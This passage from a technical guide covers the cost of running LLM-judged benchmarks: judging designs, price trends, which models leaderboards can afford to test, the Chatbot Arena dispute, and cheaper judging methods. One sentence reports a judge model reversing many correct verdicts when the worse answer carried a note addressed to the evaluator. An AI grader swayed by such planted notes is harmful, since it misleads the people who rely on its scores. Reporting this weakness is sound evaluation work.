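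### How the cost grows with the number of models

If the judge compares each contestant with a single reference model, each new contestant adds $11. If it instead compares every pair of contestants, 40 contestants make 780 pairs, which cost $8,580 to judge. Adding a 41st contestant then costs $440 instead of $11, because the judge has to compare it with each of the other 40.

A compromise is to compare every contestant with several fixed reference models. The following table shows the total judging cost for each design, using the example's prices and lengths.

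| Contestants | Pointwise | One reference model | Five reference models | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $45 | $110 | $550 | $495 |
| 40 | $180 | $440 | $2,200 | $8,580 |
| 80 | $360 | $880 | $4,400 | $34,760 |

Doubling the number of contestants doubles the cost in every column except the last, where it roughly quadruples. Comparing all pairs can be affordable for a small, closed set of models, but on a leaderboard that keeps growing, each new model costs more to add than the one before it.

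Comparing all pairs costs more but also gives more information. Suppose two contestants are 400 and 500 Elo points above the reference model. By the rating formula in the first section, they beat it 91% and 95% of the time, a gap of about four points. In a direct comparison, the stronger one would win 64% of the time, which is 14 points above an even split and much easier to detect with 500 items. A reference model that is too weak therefore makes strong contestants hard to tell apart, just as questions that are too easy do. Replacing it means comparing every contestant with the new one, which costs another $440 for 40 models but is still cheaper than comparing all pairs.

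Copies of a model saved during training can also add to the number of contestants. EleutherAI, a research group, released 154 such copies for each of its 16 Pythia models so that researchers could study how abilities develop. Judging all 2,464 copies at $11 each would cost about $27,000. The same model run with a different harness or reasoning setting also counts as a separate contestant for budgeting, since it produces its own answers.

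### Adding a panel, monthly updates and regrading

A panel of three judges with the same price and token counts triples the cost of judging, to $33 per contestant and $1,320 for 40 contestants. If the prices differ, the total is the sum of the judges' separate costs. With one judge at the example's price, one at a tenth of it and one at five times it, judging a contestant costs $67.10, including $55 for the most expensive judge.

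*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a panel at a much larger scale, to label training data rather than to run a benchmark. Three models each assessed 59,960 pairs of answers with three different prompts. The number of calls is multiplied by the number of prompts as well as the number of judges, so each pair took nine calls. The total of almost 540,000 calls would cost about $5,900 at the example's 1.1 cents per call.

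Replacing a sixth of the items each month, as LiveBench plans, means judging about 83 new items for every contestant. With one judge, this costs $1.83 per contestant, or about $73 for 40 contestants. The contestants also have to answer the new items. A full regrade costs another $440 but needs no new answers if the maintainers have stored the old ones.

These costs add up over a year. Suppose the maintainers start with 40 models. Each month they replace a sixth of the items and then add two models, so they have 64 models by the end of the year. They then regrade everything with a new judge that costs the same as the old one.

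| Work during the year | Answers | Judging against one reference model | Judging all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 40 models | $220 | $440 | $8,580 |
| Twelve monthly updates | $561 | $1,122 | $28,574 |
| 24 new models | $132 | $264 | $13,596 |
| One full regrade of 64 models | $0 | $704 | $22,176 |
| Total | $913 | $2,530 | $72,926 |

The reference model's own answers would add about $17. The initial evaluation is a sixth of the judging cost in the reference design, so a budget based on the launch alone would be far too low. The monthly updates are the largest item in both designs because they apply to every model on the list, including old ones that few people still use.

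If every contestant were a reasoning model that wrote 10,000 tokens per item, the answers would cost about $8,400 for the year, more than three times the cost of judging against one reference model but much less than the cost of judging all pairs. Maintainers therefore need to estimate the costs of both generating and judging answers before deciding where to save money.

Writing new items also costs money, and the amount varies widely. MMBench-Live's automated update cost about half a cent per question. PlaylistEval, a test of judges described below, cost 94 cents per accepted question because models had to process long videos and reject many drafts. At that price, 83 new questions a month would cost $78, slightly more than judging 40 contestants' answers to them. Neither per-question figure includes the time people spend checking the questions.

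### What seventeen judges cost on the same comparisons

Islam and Song (2026) published unusually detailed costs in *PLAYLISTEVAL*. Their benchmark tests judges on 630 pairs of answers to questions about video collections of about 100 hours each. In each pair, one answer contains more or worse errors about what the videos show. The judge receives 128 still frames with the matching transcript or audio and must choose the better answer. On a sample of the pairs, people agreed with the intended choice 93.0% of the time.

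Running all 17 judges once over the 630 pairs cost $340.16. Seven were hosted models, which accounted for $245.39:

| Hosted judge | Tokens (millions) | Total cost | Cost per verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.5 | $82.21 | 13.0 cents | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.2 | $68.60 | 10.9 cents | 71.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 32.4 | $33.92 | 5.4 cents | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23.5 | $25.79 | 4.1 cents | 72.5% |
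| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.9 | $21.44 | 3.4 cents | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 54.0 | $9.11 | 1.4 cents | 59.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 34.5 | $4.32 | 0.7 cents | 67.5% |

Price is a poor guide to a judge's quality, at least for this task. The most expensive judge cost almost four times as much as the most accurate one, and Qwen 3.7 Flash cost half as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite but was eight points more accurate. Every judge assessed the same pairs, but the highest token count was almost three times the lowest, partly because some judges received audio and others a transcript.

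Islam and Song ran the other ten judges on their own GPUs and priced each GPU hour at $4, so the cost depended on time instead of tokens. These judges weren't always cheaper. Qwen 3.5 9B took 6.2 hours and cost $24.61, more than Gemini 3.7 Flash, and its accuracy was only 56.7%. VideoJudge-3B was the cheapest of all at 97 cents, but its accuracy was 48.3%, no better than random guessing.

Human verdicts cost much more than model verdicts. Three people judged each of 152 sampled pairs, at an average wage of $8.23 an hour, and each pair cost about $4.70. The most accurate model cost less than a hundredth of that. The difference would probably be smaller on text-only benchmarks, because people would need less time for each comparison.

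The results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite provide a check on the formula. Each verdict used about 84,000 input tokens and 1,447 output tokens. Comparing the model's bills at several reasoning settings implies prices of about $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens. At those prices, the formula gives $9.08 for the 630 pairs; the actual cost was $9.11.

Input made up 87% of that bill. Raising the reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting increased the output more than fivefold but raised the total cost by only 15%, from $8.26 to $9.50. Using sharper images more than doubled the input and doubled the cost to $18.83, while improving accuracy by 1.3 points. Which settings affect the budget most depends on whether a judge mainly processes input or generates output.

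This is also a reason to avoid blended prices, which average input and output prices at a fixed ratio. A blend of three parts input to one part output would put Flash-Lite at about $23, two and a half times the real cost, and the worked example at $14 per contestant instead of $11.

Islam and Song's main results come from showing the judge each pair of answers in one order. They ran five of the judges a second time with the answers swapped. Flash-Lite was right on 59.5% of pairs in the first order and 62.5% in the second, but on only 37.3% in both. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right in both orders on 65.2%. The second call doubles the cost, but without it a maintainer would not know how many of the weaker judge's correct verdicts depended on the order.

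### Why falling prices may not reduce the bill

Judging can cost more even after prices fall if the number of tokens or calls grows enough. Suppose the judge's prices in the worked example halve to $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and the maintainers turn on a reasoning mode in which the judge writes 2,500 tokens instead of 500. Each call then costs 1.55 cents, so judging a contestant costs $15.50, up from $11.

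Estimates of how fast prices are falling also differ greatly. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives one of the highest. It tracked the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteenfold per year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an extreme example of falling prices. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score for about 0.04 cents. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold per year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold per year. Roodman and Bye caution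 that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated an even wider range, with the price per token at a given level of performance falling between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the level.

The Oxford researcher Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found much slower declines in posted prices per token between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu first followed individual models and found that their own prices fell by only about 7% a year. Zhu then estimated the price of a given level of capability with a regression:

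$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

Here *p* is a provider's price for a model in month *t*, θ is the model's capability estimated from many benchmarks, and δ captures that month's price change at constant capability. The other terms are a constant α, the effect β of capability on price, and the remaining variation ε. On this measure, prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

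The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly. The quality-adjusted price fell only because new models were more capable than the old ones but cost about as much. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026, so maintainers can't count on the price of judging dropping a little every month.

Applied to the $440 bill, the three measures give very different forecasts:

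| Measure | What stays the same | Fall in one year | The $440 bill a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, individual models | The model | 7% | $409 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Capability, across the models on sale | 40% | $264 |
| Roodman | The benchmark score, reached by the cheapest route | Thirteenfold | $34 |

The first row applies to a maintainer who keeps the same judge so that scores remain comparable. The other rows apply only if the maintainer changes judges and a cheaper model with the same benchmark results grades equally well. Neither Zhu nor Roodman tested models as graders.

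The measures also differ in two other ways. Roodman's cost per question includes all the tokens a model uses, so unlike Zhu's price per token, it falls if a newer model needs fewer of them. Roodman also follows only the cheapest option at each score, while Zhu's regression covers 496 models across the market. That second difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level, which is still far less than thirteenfold.

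A price per completed task would come closer to Roodman's measure. The first version of Zhu's paper included a result for this price, but Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. One of the new estimates is a rise of 0.31 a year on a logarithmic scale, with an interval from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45.

The main problem was that Zhu lacked historical token counts. Zhu had a single measurement for each model, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices. Zhu's figures for completed tasks therefore neither contradict nor confirm Roodman's estimate. Maintainers can avoid this gap by storing the token counts and prices of every run.

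If a suitable judge does appear at a thirteenth of the price, regrading all 40 models with it would cost only $34. The harder part of switching would be measuring how much the new judge changes the scores (see "Replacing the judge").

The cost of the answers is harder to reduce, because a benchmark has to test particular models. A maintainer who wants a score for o3 must pay o3's price, even if a newer model answers the same questions for far less. New models can also use many more tokens. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, used Artificial Analysis's budgets to show that models that write out their reasoning cost more to test. The expense makes independent testing difficult for startups and academic groups.

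Epoch AI has argued that high running costs may be temporary for any given capability, since the cost of reaching it falls quickly. Someone who only needs to know whether AI can do a certain task could therefore wait for a cheaper model. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025), also of Epoch AI, gives a reason to test early. An ability that is expensive today may soon be cheap enough for many people to use, so early testing gives others time to prepare. Cottier estimated that thorough, timely testing of the most capable models could cost millions of dollars a year.

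## Choosing which models to evaluate

Few maintainers can afford to test every model at every setting as often as they would like, so the budget determines which models appear on a leaderboard and how far readers can trust the ranking.

### Forty models once or ten models four times

In the previous section's example, a reasoning model's answers cost $50.50 and judging them costs $11. A budget of $2,460 pays for 40 full runs, which could cover 40 models once or 10 models four times. If each model's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, as in the GardenBench example, averaging four runs reduces the standard deviation to 1.1 points.

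| | 40 models, one run each | 10 models, four runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a model's score | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Gap between two equally good models that chance exceeds only 5% of the time | 6.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Average amount by which luck inflates the top score if all the models are equally good | 4.8 points | 1.7 points |

Running forty models once each works for broad questions, such as whether open models are catching up with closed ones, because chance errors largely cancel out in averages. It can't determine the order of models whose scores are a few points apart, and the top model's score is probably inflated by chance.

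A single run also can't show how consistent a model is. Suppose model A always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks, while model B has a 60% chance of solving each task. Over four runs, both average about 60%, but A solves 60 tasks all four times and B only about 13. Hugging Face cites a case on τ-bench, a customer service simulation, in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight of eight runs. However, repeating the runs doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions.

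With the same budget, maintainers can use a mixed plan in which they run 28 models once, then run the top four three more times each. They should rank those four using only the new runs, because luck in the first run helped put them in the top four.

Real models also differ greatly in cost. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 305 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% of the tasks at $9.56 per task, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna completed 74.4% at 51 cents per task. A full run costs about $2,900 for Sol and $156 for Luna. Judging adds roughly $250 to each, so testing Sol costs almost eight times as much as testing Luna.

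### What maintainers leave out to save money

Evaluations sometimes leave out models that are too expensive to run. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 14 decision models, which return probabilities instead of written text and could serve as cheap judges. Subramanian excluded six others because of their cost or limits on requests, and also left out some of the highest-ranked decision models because they required GPUs with at least 80 GB of memory. Subramanian therefore treats the best results as a lower bound on what such models can do. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of legal reasoning, tested only three models on India's 2023 exam for Advocates-on-Record, citing limited bandwidth and resources.

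High-effort settings can cost several times as much as low-effort ones. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Claude Sonnet 5 took about six times as many turns at maximum effort as at low effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). The evaluation group METR points out that a score at one fixed level of spending is enough only if further spending barely changes it. Suppose model A scores 60% at $1 per task and 62% at $10, while model B scores 50% and 75%. A maintainer who tests only at $1 will rank A above B, which is the wrong order for anyone willing to spend $10.

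Skipping repeat runs is another easy way to save money. Wang and colleagues ran each contestant once, following the original OSWorld benchmark. They say this is because evaluation costs up to thousands of dollars per model and they expect little variation across more than 300 tasks. They also ran each candidate judge once to save money, after early trials in which its agreement with human labels varied by at most 0.6 points. The top four contestants finished within two points of one another, or about six tasks, so one run each is weak evidence for their order.

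Older models drop out because maintainers have to rerun them whenever the questions change. Maintainers can't rerun models that providers have withdrawn (see "Linking scores from different versions").

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), from Princeton University and its partners, started with broad coverage and later switched to repeated tests on fewer benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine existing benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The tests took 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task, and cost about $40,000. Much of the value came from running the models under comparable conditions, since earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same agent harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

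The average cost of testing one agent ranged from $13 on ScienceAgentBench to $452 on Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites. The team estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half the cost of the whole project, and tested Claude Sonnet 4 instead. Four evaluations of Sonnet 4, covering two harnesses and two reasoning settings, cost about $3,760.

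The HAL team ran most evaluations only once because repeating them was too expensive. It tested GPT-5 and o3 only at medium effort, and used 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's default spending limit, $5,000 a month even for its highest tier of customers, was another constraint. The team also lost about $1,000 on a customer-service harness whose built-in examples turned out to include test questions.

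The missing Opus result might not have been a record. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning effort produced equal or lower accuracy. The team tested Opus 4.1 on eight benchmarks, and it was among the models with the best accuracy for their cost on only one of them.

Kapoor and colleagues planned to keep adding models to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) for two years, but they have since paused additions to study reliability. In November 2026, the pause was still in force and the HAL website listed 26,597 runs. The newest models among its top entries were Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, still led with 38.8%. That is the best score HAL has recorded on the test, but current agents may be able to do much better.

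*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers more models than HAL but far fewer benchmarks. The researchers tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench. With five attempts at each task, that came to 14,325 runs, two-thirds as many as HAL used for nine benchmarks. They also reworded the instructions and simulated technical faults.

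The study measures the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. An earlier formula gave every mixed result a zero, and the team corrected it after outside researchers reported the mistake. The study found that large gains in accuracy over two years had brought only small gains in reliability.

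Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranks the most accurate of its 15 agents, at 80.0%, only third in overall reliability, a difference that single runs would miss. The tracker has gaps, since the team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published its final version. According to Hugging Face, repeating the original HAL runs eight times would raise their cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. With eight repeats, the original budget would have covered roughly one model instead of nine.

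### How missing models change the results

If maintainers left models out at random, averages would be less certain but not biased. Maintainers on a tight budget instead leave out expensive models, which often score well. Wang and colleagues tested expensive models, so their results show what a smaller team would miss if it could test only models that cost less than $3 per task.

| | All 14 models | The eight models under $3 per task |
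|---|---|---|
| Average score | 54.8% | 44.1% |
| Best score | 77.7% | 76.4% |
| Leader | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 |

The average falls by more than ten points, although no model's score has changed. The best score barely moves because Sonnet 5, which cost less than half as much as Opus 4.8, did almost as well. The smaller list would estimate the best available performance well but the average poorly.

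A benchmark can show a false trend if its budget changes over time. Suppose the best expensive model scores 50%, 60% and 70% in successive years, and the best cheap model scores 40%, 50% and 60%. A team that can afford expensive models only in the first two years will record best scores of 50%, 60% and 60%, so progress appears to stop. If a grant lets the team test an expensive model that scores 80% the next year, the chart will show a jump of 20 points. Comparing only cheap models throughout would avoid both errors, but it would track progress only among cheap models.

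A benchmark can support the claim that a new model is the best only if it includes every serious rival. If an important model is missing, "best of the 14 models tested" is still accurate. Maintainers can list the models they skipped, with the reason and the estimated cost of evaluating each one. They can also calculate how much a missing model could change an average. If nine of ten models average 50%, the average for all ten must be between 45% and 55%, because the missing score is between 0% and 100%.

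### Credits and early access from developers

Developers can fill some of these gaps by paying for tests of their own models. OpenAI gave HAL credits for its models, and Google later did too. Credits make it easier to test the donor's models more often or at more settings, though they don't change how a program grades an answer. A leaderboard could therefore have complete results for some companies and gaps for others, even if it scores all answers fairly.

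Early access lets evaluators publish results when a model comes out. Artificial Analysis worked with Anthropic to evaluate Sonnet 5 before its release, and still reported that the model scored lower overall than Opus 4.8 and cost about 15% more per task at standard prices. But developers decide which evaluators get early access and to which models, so readers should know about these arrangements and any credits that came with them.

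### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, shows people two anonymous answers to a prompt and asks them to choose the better one. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that models were treated unequally in how they entered the arena, how often they appeared and how they left.

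Some large developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best. Meta had as many as 27 private variants on the arena in one month before it released Llama 4. Models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

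Arena data can help developers improve their models' scores on similar tests. In one experiment, raising the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses prompts from the arena, so this doesn't show that the model improved at other tasks.

The arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can make Bradley-Terry ratings less reliable, because old and new models may then have few opponents in common.

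The researchers disclose that they have a stake in the dispute. Several work at Cohere, whose models compete on the arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few comparisons. They also submitted their own private variants to measure the advantage.

LMArena, which runs the arena, rejected the study's conclusions but promised some changes. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said its policy would explicitly allow all developers to test several variants, within the system's limits, and that it would clearly mark retired models. It also argued that any bias from picking the best variant disappears quickly as new votes arrive. The technology news site The Decoder quotes LMArena as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers satisfy people's preferences.

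The two sides disagree most about how much a developer gains by choosing the best variant. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, disputes a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised a rating by 100 points. Its own simulation used 50 identical variants and showed a negligible difference.

A rough calculation supports the rebuttal for identical variants. LMArena used to announce a privately tested model after 2,000 votes, when a rating would have a standard deviation of about 8 points from chance alone. The highest-rated of 20 identical variants would then be rated about 15 points too high on average, and new votes would gradually remove the error. For the same selection to produce a gain of 100 points, the standard deviation would have to be about 54.

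However, real variants can differ by more than chance, so a developer can find the version that voters like most, and new votes won't remove that advantage. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a customized model, optimized for human preference. The evidence that developers had unequal opportunities is therefore stronger than the evidence for a 100-point gain. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time.

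### Rules for adding and archiving models

Maintainers can reduce bias by choosing entry rules before they see any results. Each common rule has its own weakness.

| Rule | Main advantage | Likely problem | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every new model | Maintainers don't pick favorites | Rising costs crowd out repeat runs | Set a cost limit and list the models above it |
| Invite selected models | The budget is predictable | Well-known developers get in more easily | Publish the selection criteria in advance |
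| Screen cheaply before a full run | More money goes to promising models | A good model can fail by chance | Retest models near the cutoff |
| Let developers submit results | Developers pay for the runs | Poor results may stay private | Require registration before a run and publish every result |
| Archive old models | Updates cost less | Long-term comparisons become harder | Keep old scores public and retest a few old models |

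Subramanian screened models to control costs. Each candidate from a public catalog received 100 test calls and qualified for the full evaluation if it handled them reliably and would cost no more than $4 to test. A pilot of this size is good for finding technical faults and estimating costs but less reliable for judging ability. For example, if a maintainer requires at least 55% on 100 questions, a model whose true score is 60% will fail about one time in eight.

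Screening models for one quality, such as accuracy, can also miss weaknesses in another. Mercury-Decide was among the more accurate judges in Subramanian's study, but it reversed 49% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer included a note addressed to the evaluator.

Android Bench, a benchmark published on Google's site for Android developers, regularly archives models. According to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026), the maintainers added one model and archived seven on June 9, 2026. One of the seven, GPT 5.3 Codex, had been added only two months earlier. On July 8 the maintainers added eight more models and switched to a different testing framework. Comparing a July model with one archived in June may therefore also mean comparing two frameworks.

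Archiving is better than silent removal because readers can still find the old scores. It can also save a lot of money, since monthly updates were the largest judging cost in the previous section's annual budget. A maintainer might keep the best model from each past year active, so that a chart of progress doesn't depend entirely on old runs. Evaluating every model on fewer items also saves money (see "Cutting the cost of judging").

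### Sharing results through Every Eval Ever

Different groups often pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks. Hugging Face reports that an independent reproduction of HAL cost $46,000, slightly more than the original. Reproductions help find errors, but a group with a new question could often start from the models' existing answers.

Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a shared format for evaluation results. The project includes programs that check files and convert results from widely used evaluation software, such as HELM and Inspect AI. Dozens of contributors have added results to its public collection. If the results include the models' full answers, other researchers can regrade those answers with a new judge.

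Hugging Face argues that using each result from an expensive benchmark twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined, but it gives no calculation to support this. The saving depends on how well contributors describe their runs. Together AI, which hosts models, once replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version without changing the name customers used to request it. Unless a shared score includes the date, provider, harness and settings, another team may combine results from two different models. A large collection can also have the same gaps as a single leaderboard, because contributors can upload only results they could afford to produce.

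### Cost as a barrier to independent safety testing

Outside safety testers often need many attempts per model, because a dangerous behavior may be rare. If a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 attempts, a tester who can afford 300 attempts has a 74% chance of never seeing it, compared with about 5% for 3,000 attempts. Cutting attempts to save money can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

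In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that larger security tests were becoming too expensive to build and run. Some testers had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared one connection with other testers, and its usage limits prevented large evaluations. More money would not solve this unless developers also gave testers more time and access.

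New test questions can be expensive too. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder security benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, ten such questions would cost at least $500,000, not including the cost of testing models.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with developers because access is voluntary. He attributes short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks to that dependence. It also affects which results the public sees, since a company can withhold access from a critical tester or grant it too late for thorough testing. Public funding for computing would help testers afford more runs on released models, but testing a model before release would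 still require the developer's cooperation.

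## Cutting the cost of judging

In the worked example, comparing 40 contestants with one reference model costs $440, or 1.1 cents per call. Maintainers can reduce that bill by paying less per call or by making fewer calls. Of these methods, only testing on fewer items also reduces the cost of the contestants' own answers.

### Searching for a cheaper judge

In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) searched 4,480 ways to set up a pairwise judge. The setups combined seven open-weight models, 80 prompts, four temperatures (which control how random the output is), and the choice of judging each pair in one order or both.

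The researchers eliminated weak setups in rounds. All 4,480 setups judged 400 pairs of answers for which human preferences were known, the best 1,200 judged 1,200 pairs, and the best 400 judged 3,548. This took about a third as many verdicts as running every setup on every pair. They also scored each setup by how often it agreed with human verdicts, which takes far fewer verdicts than having each setup rank a whole group of models. The search cost about $2,000, compared with an estimated $2 million for the usual method. The "1/1000" in the paper's title refers to the cost of this search, not the cost of running the judge afterwards.

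Salinas and colleagues tested the winning judges by using them to rank 20 models on ArenaHard's 500 prompts and comparing the results with Chatbot Arena's human ratings.

| Judge | Cost per 1,000 verdicts | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, ArenaHard's prompt | $75 | 0.82 ± 0.12 |
| GPT-4, ArenaHard's prompt | $50 | 0.90 ± 0.06 |
| Best small open judge | $0.21 | 0.81 ± 0.10 |
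| Best medium open judge | $0.48 | 0.93 ± 0.05 |
| Best large open judge | $0.48 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
| Always choosing the longer answer | – | 0.50 ± 0.21 |

The medium judge costs about a hundredth as much as GPT-4 and ranks the models about as well, although 20 models are too few to show which judge is better. The saving is much smaller if a maintainer already uses a cheap judge. On a separate set of chat prompts, GPT-4o mini with ArenaHard's prompt matched human verdicts 50% of the time at $1.20 per 1,000, while the medium judge matched them 47% of the time at $0.48. Random guessing would match 33%, because ties are a third possible verdict.

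Some of the best settings also save money. Asking a judge to explain its verdict, or to answer the question itself first, reduced its agreement with people. Leaving out these steps also shortens the output, and in the worked example, cutting it from 500 tokens to 20 would reduce the price of a call from 1.1 cents to 0.62 cents. But the seven models in the search were not reasoning models, and Salinas and colleagues caution that their advice on prompts may change as models gain abilities like reasoning. Judging each pair in both orders improved agreement, so dropping the second call is a poor way to save money.

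The search selected judges only for agreement and cost, so it could pick a judge with a stronger bias toward long or polished answers. A judge can also do badly on unfamiliar questions. JudgeLM-7B and PandaLM-7B, two small models trained specifically for judging, matched human verdicts on the same chat prompts 42% and 38% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched them 42% of the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that specially trained judges can perform better at smaller sizes, but ask how well such judges work on newer models and new questions. A maintainer can check this by having people grade a sample of the benchmark's own answers.

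### Asking a small judge several times

Averaging several scores reduces the noise in a judge's verdicts, and a small judge may be cheap enough to call many times. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a test of judges. Each question has four answers, which the judge scores from 1 to 10. The judge passes only if the correct answer alone gets the highest score. In some runs, the prompt also included a one-sentence criterion for the type of question, such as whether the reasoning in a mathematical answer is valid.

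| Judge | Scores per answer | Extra criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | No | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini with the extra criterion were as accurate as eight from the full model without it, and cost about a quarter as much. Three scores gave about 70% of the gain from eight. The criterion cost almost nothing because it added only a few input tokens.

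Lail and Markham requested eight scores in a single call and counted the input only once, so eight scores cost only five times as much as one. In the worked example, eight outputs from one call would cost 0.6 + 8 × 0.5 = 4.6 cents, while eight separate calls would cost 8.8 cents. Maintainers need to check that their provider supports multiple outputs per call.

Part of the accuracy gain may come from breaking ties. With one score per answer, GPT-5.4 produced a tie on 20.4% of questions, and every tie counted as an error. With eight scores, ties fell to 4.5%, a drop of 16 points, while accuracy rose by 10 points. Repeated scoring may therefore help less in pairwise judging, where the judge usually has to pick a winner.

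Lail and Markham also tried sending only the difficult answers to the larger model. They treated an answer as difficult if the small judge's scores for it varied widely, but such variation was a weak sign of error. One version reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while having the small judge score each answer eight times reached 79.2% at 1.2 times. Showing the judge a scored example helped slightly when it gave one score per answer and hardly at all when it gave eight.

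Lail and Markham work at an evaluation vendor, Composo AI. They tested judges on short texts with reasoning turned off, so repeats may add less for a judge that reasons before it answers. Repeats can't remove a systematic error, such as a bias toward one company's models. Even after eight repeats, GPT-5.4 mini chose the same winner as the full model on only 78.7% of questions, so switching between them would change some scores (see "Replacing the judge").

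### Repeating only where the scores vary

A model judge gives some answers almost the same score on every call and others very different scores. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses this difference to divide a fixed number of calls among the answers.

If a judge's scores for an answer have variance σ² and the maintainer averages *n* of them, the average has an error variance of σ²/*n*. Suppose the scores for two answers have variances of 4 and 1, and the maintainer can afford 100 calls.

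| Calls for each answer | Error variance, first answer | Error variance, second answer | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 4/50 = 0.08 | 1/50 = 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 80 and 20 | 4/80 = 0.05 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.05 |

At 80 and 20 the errors are equal, so moving a call in either direction would make one of them worse. With *K* answers and *B* calls, the same reasoning gives

$$n_i = B\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}$$

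An even split would need 160 calls to reduce the worse error variance to 0.05, so the uneven split saves 60.

Maintainers don't know the variances in advance, so Saha and colleagues' method first estimates them by judging every answer the same number of times. It then gives each new call to the answer with the highest estimated error variance, using a deliberately high estimate of σ² so that it doesn't neglect an answer whose first few scores happened to agree.

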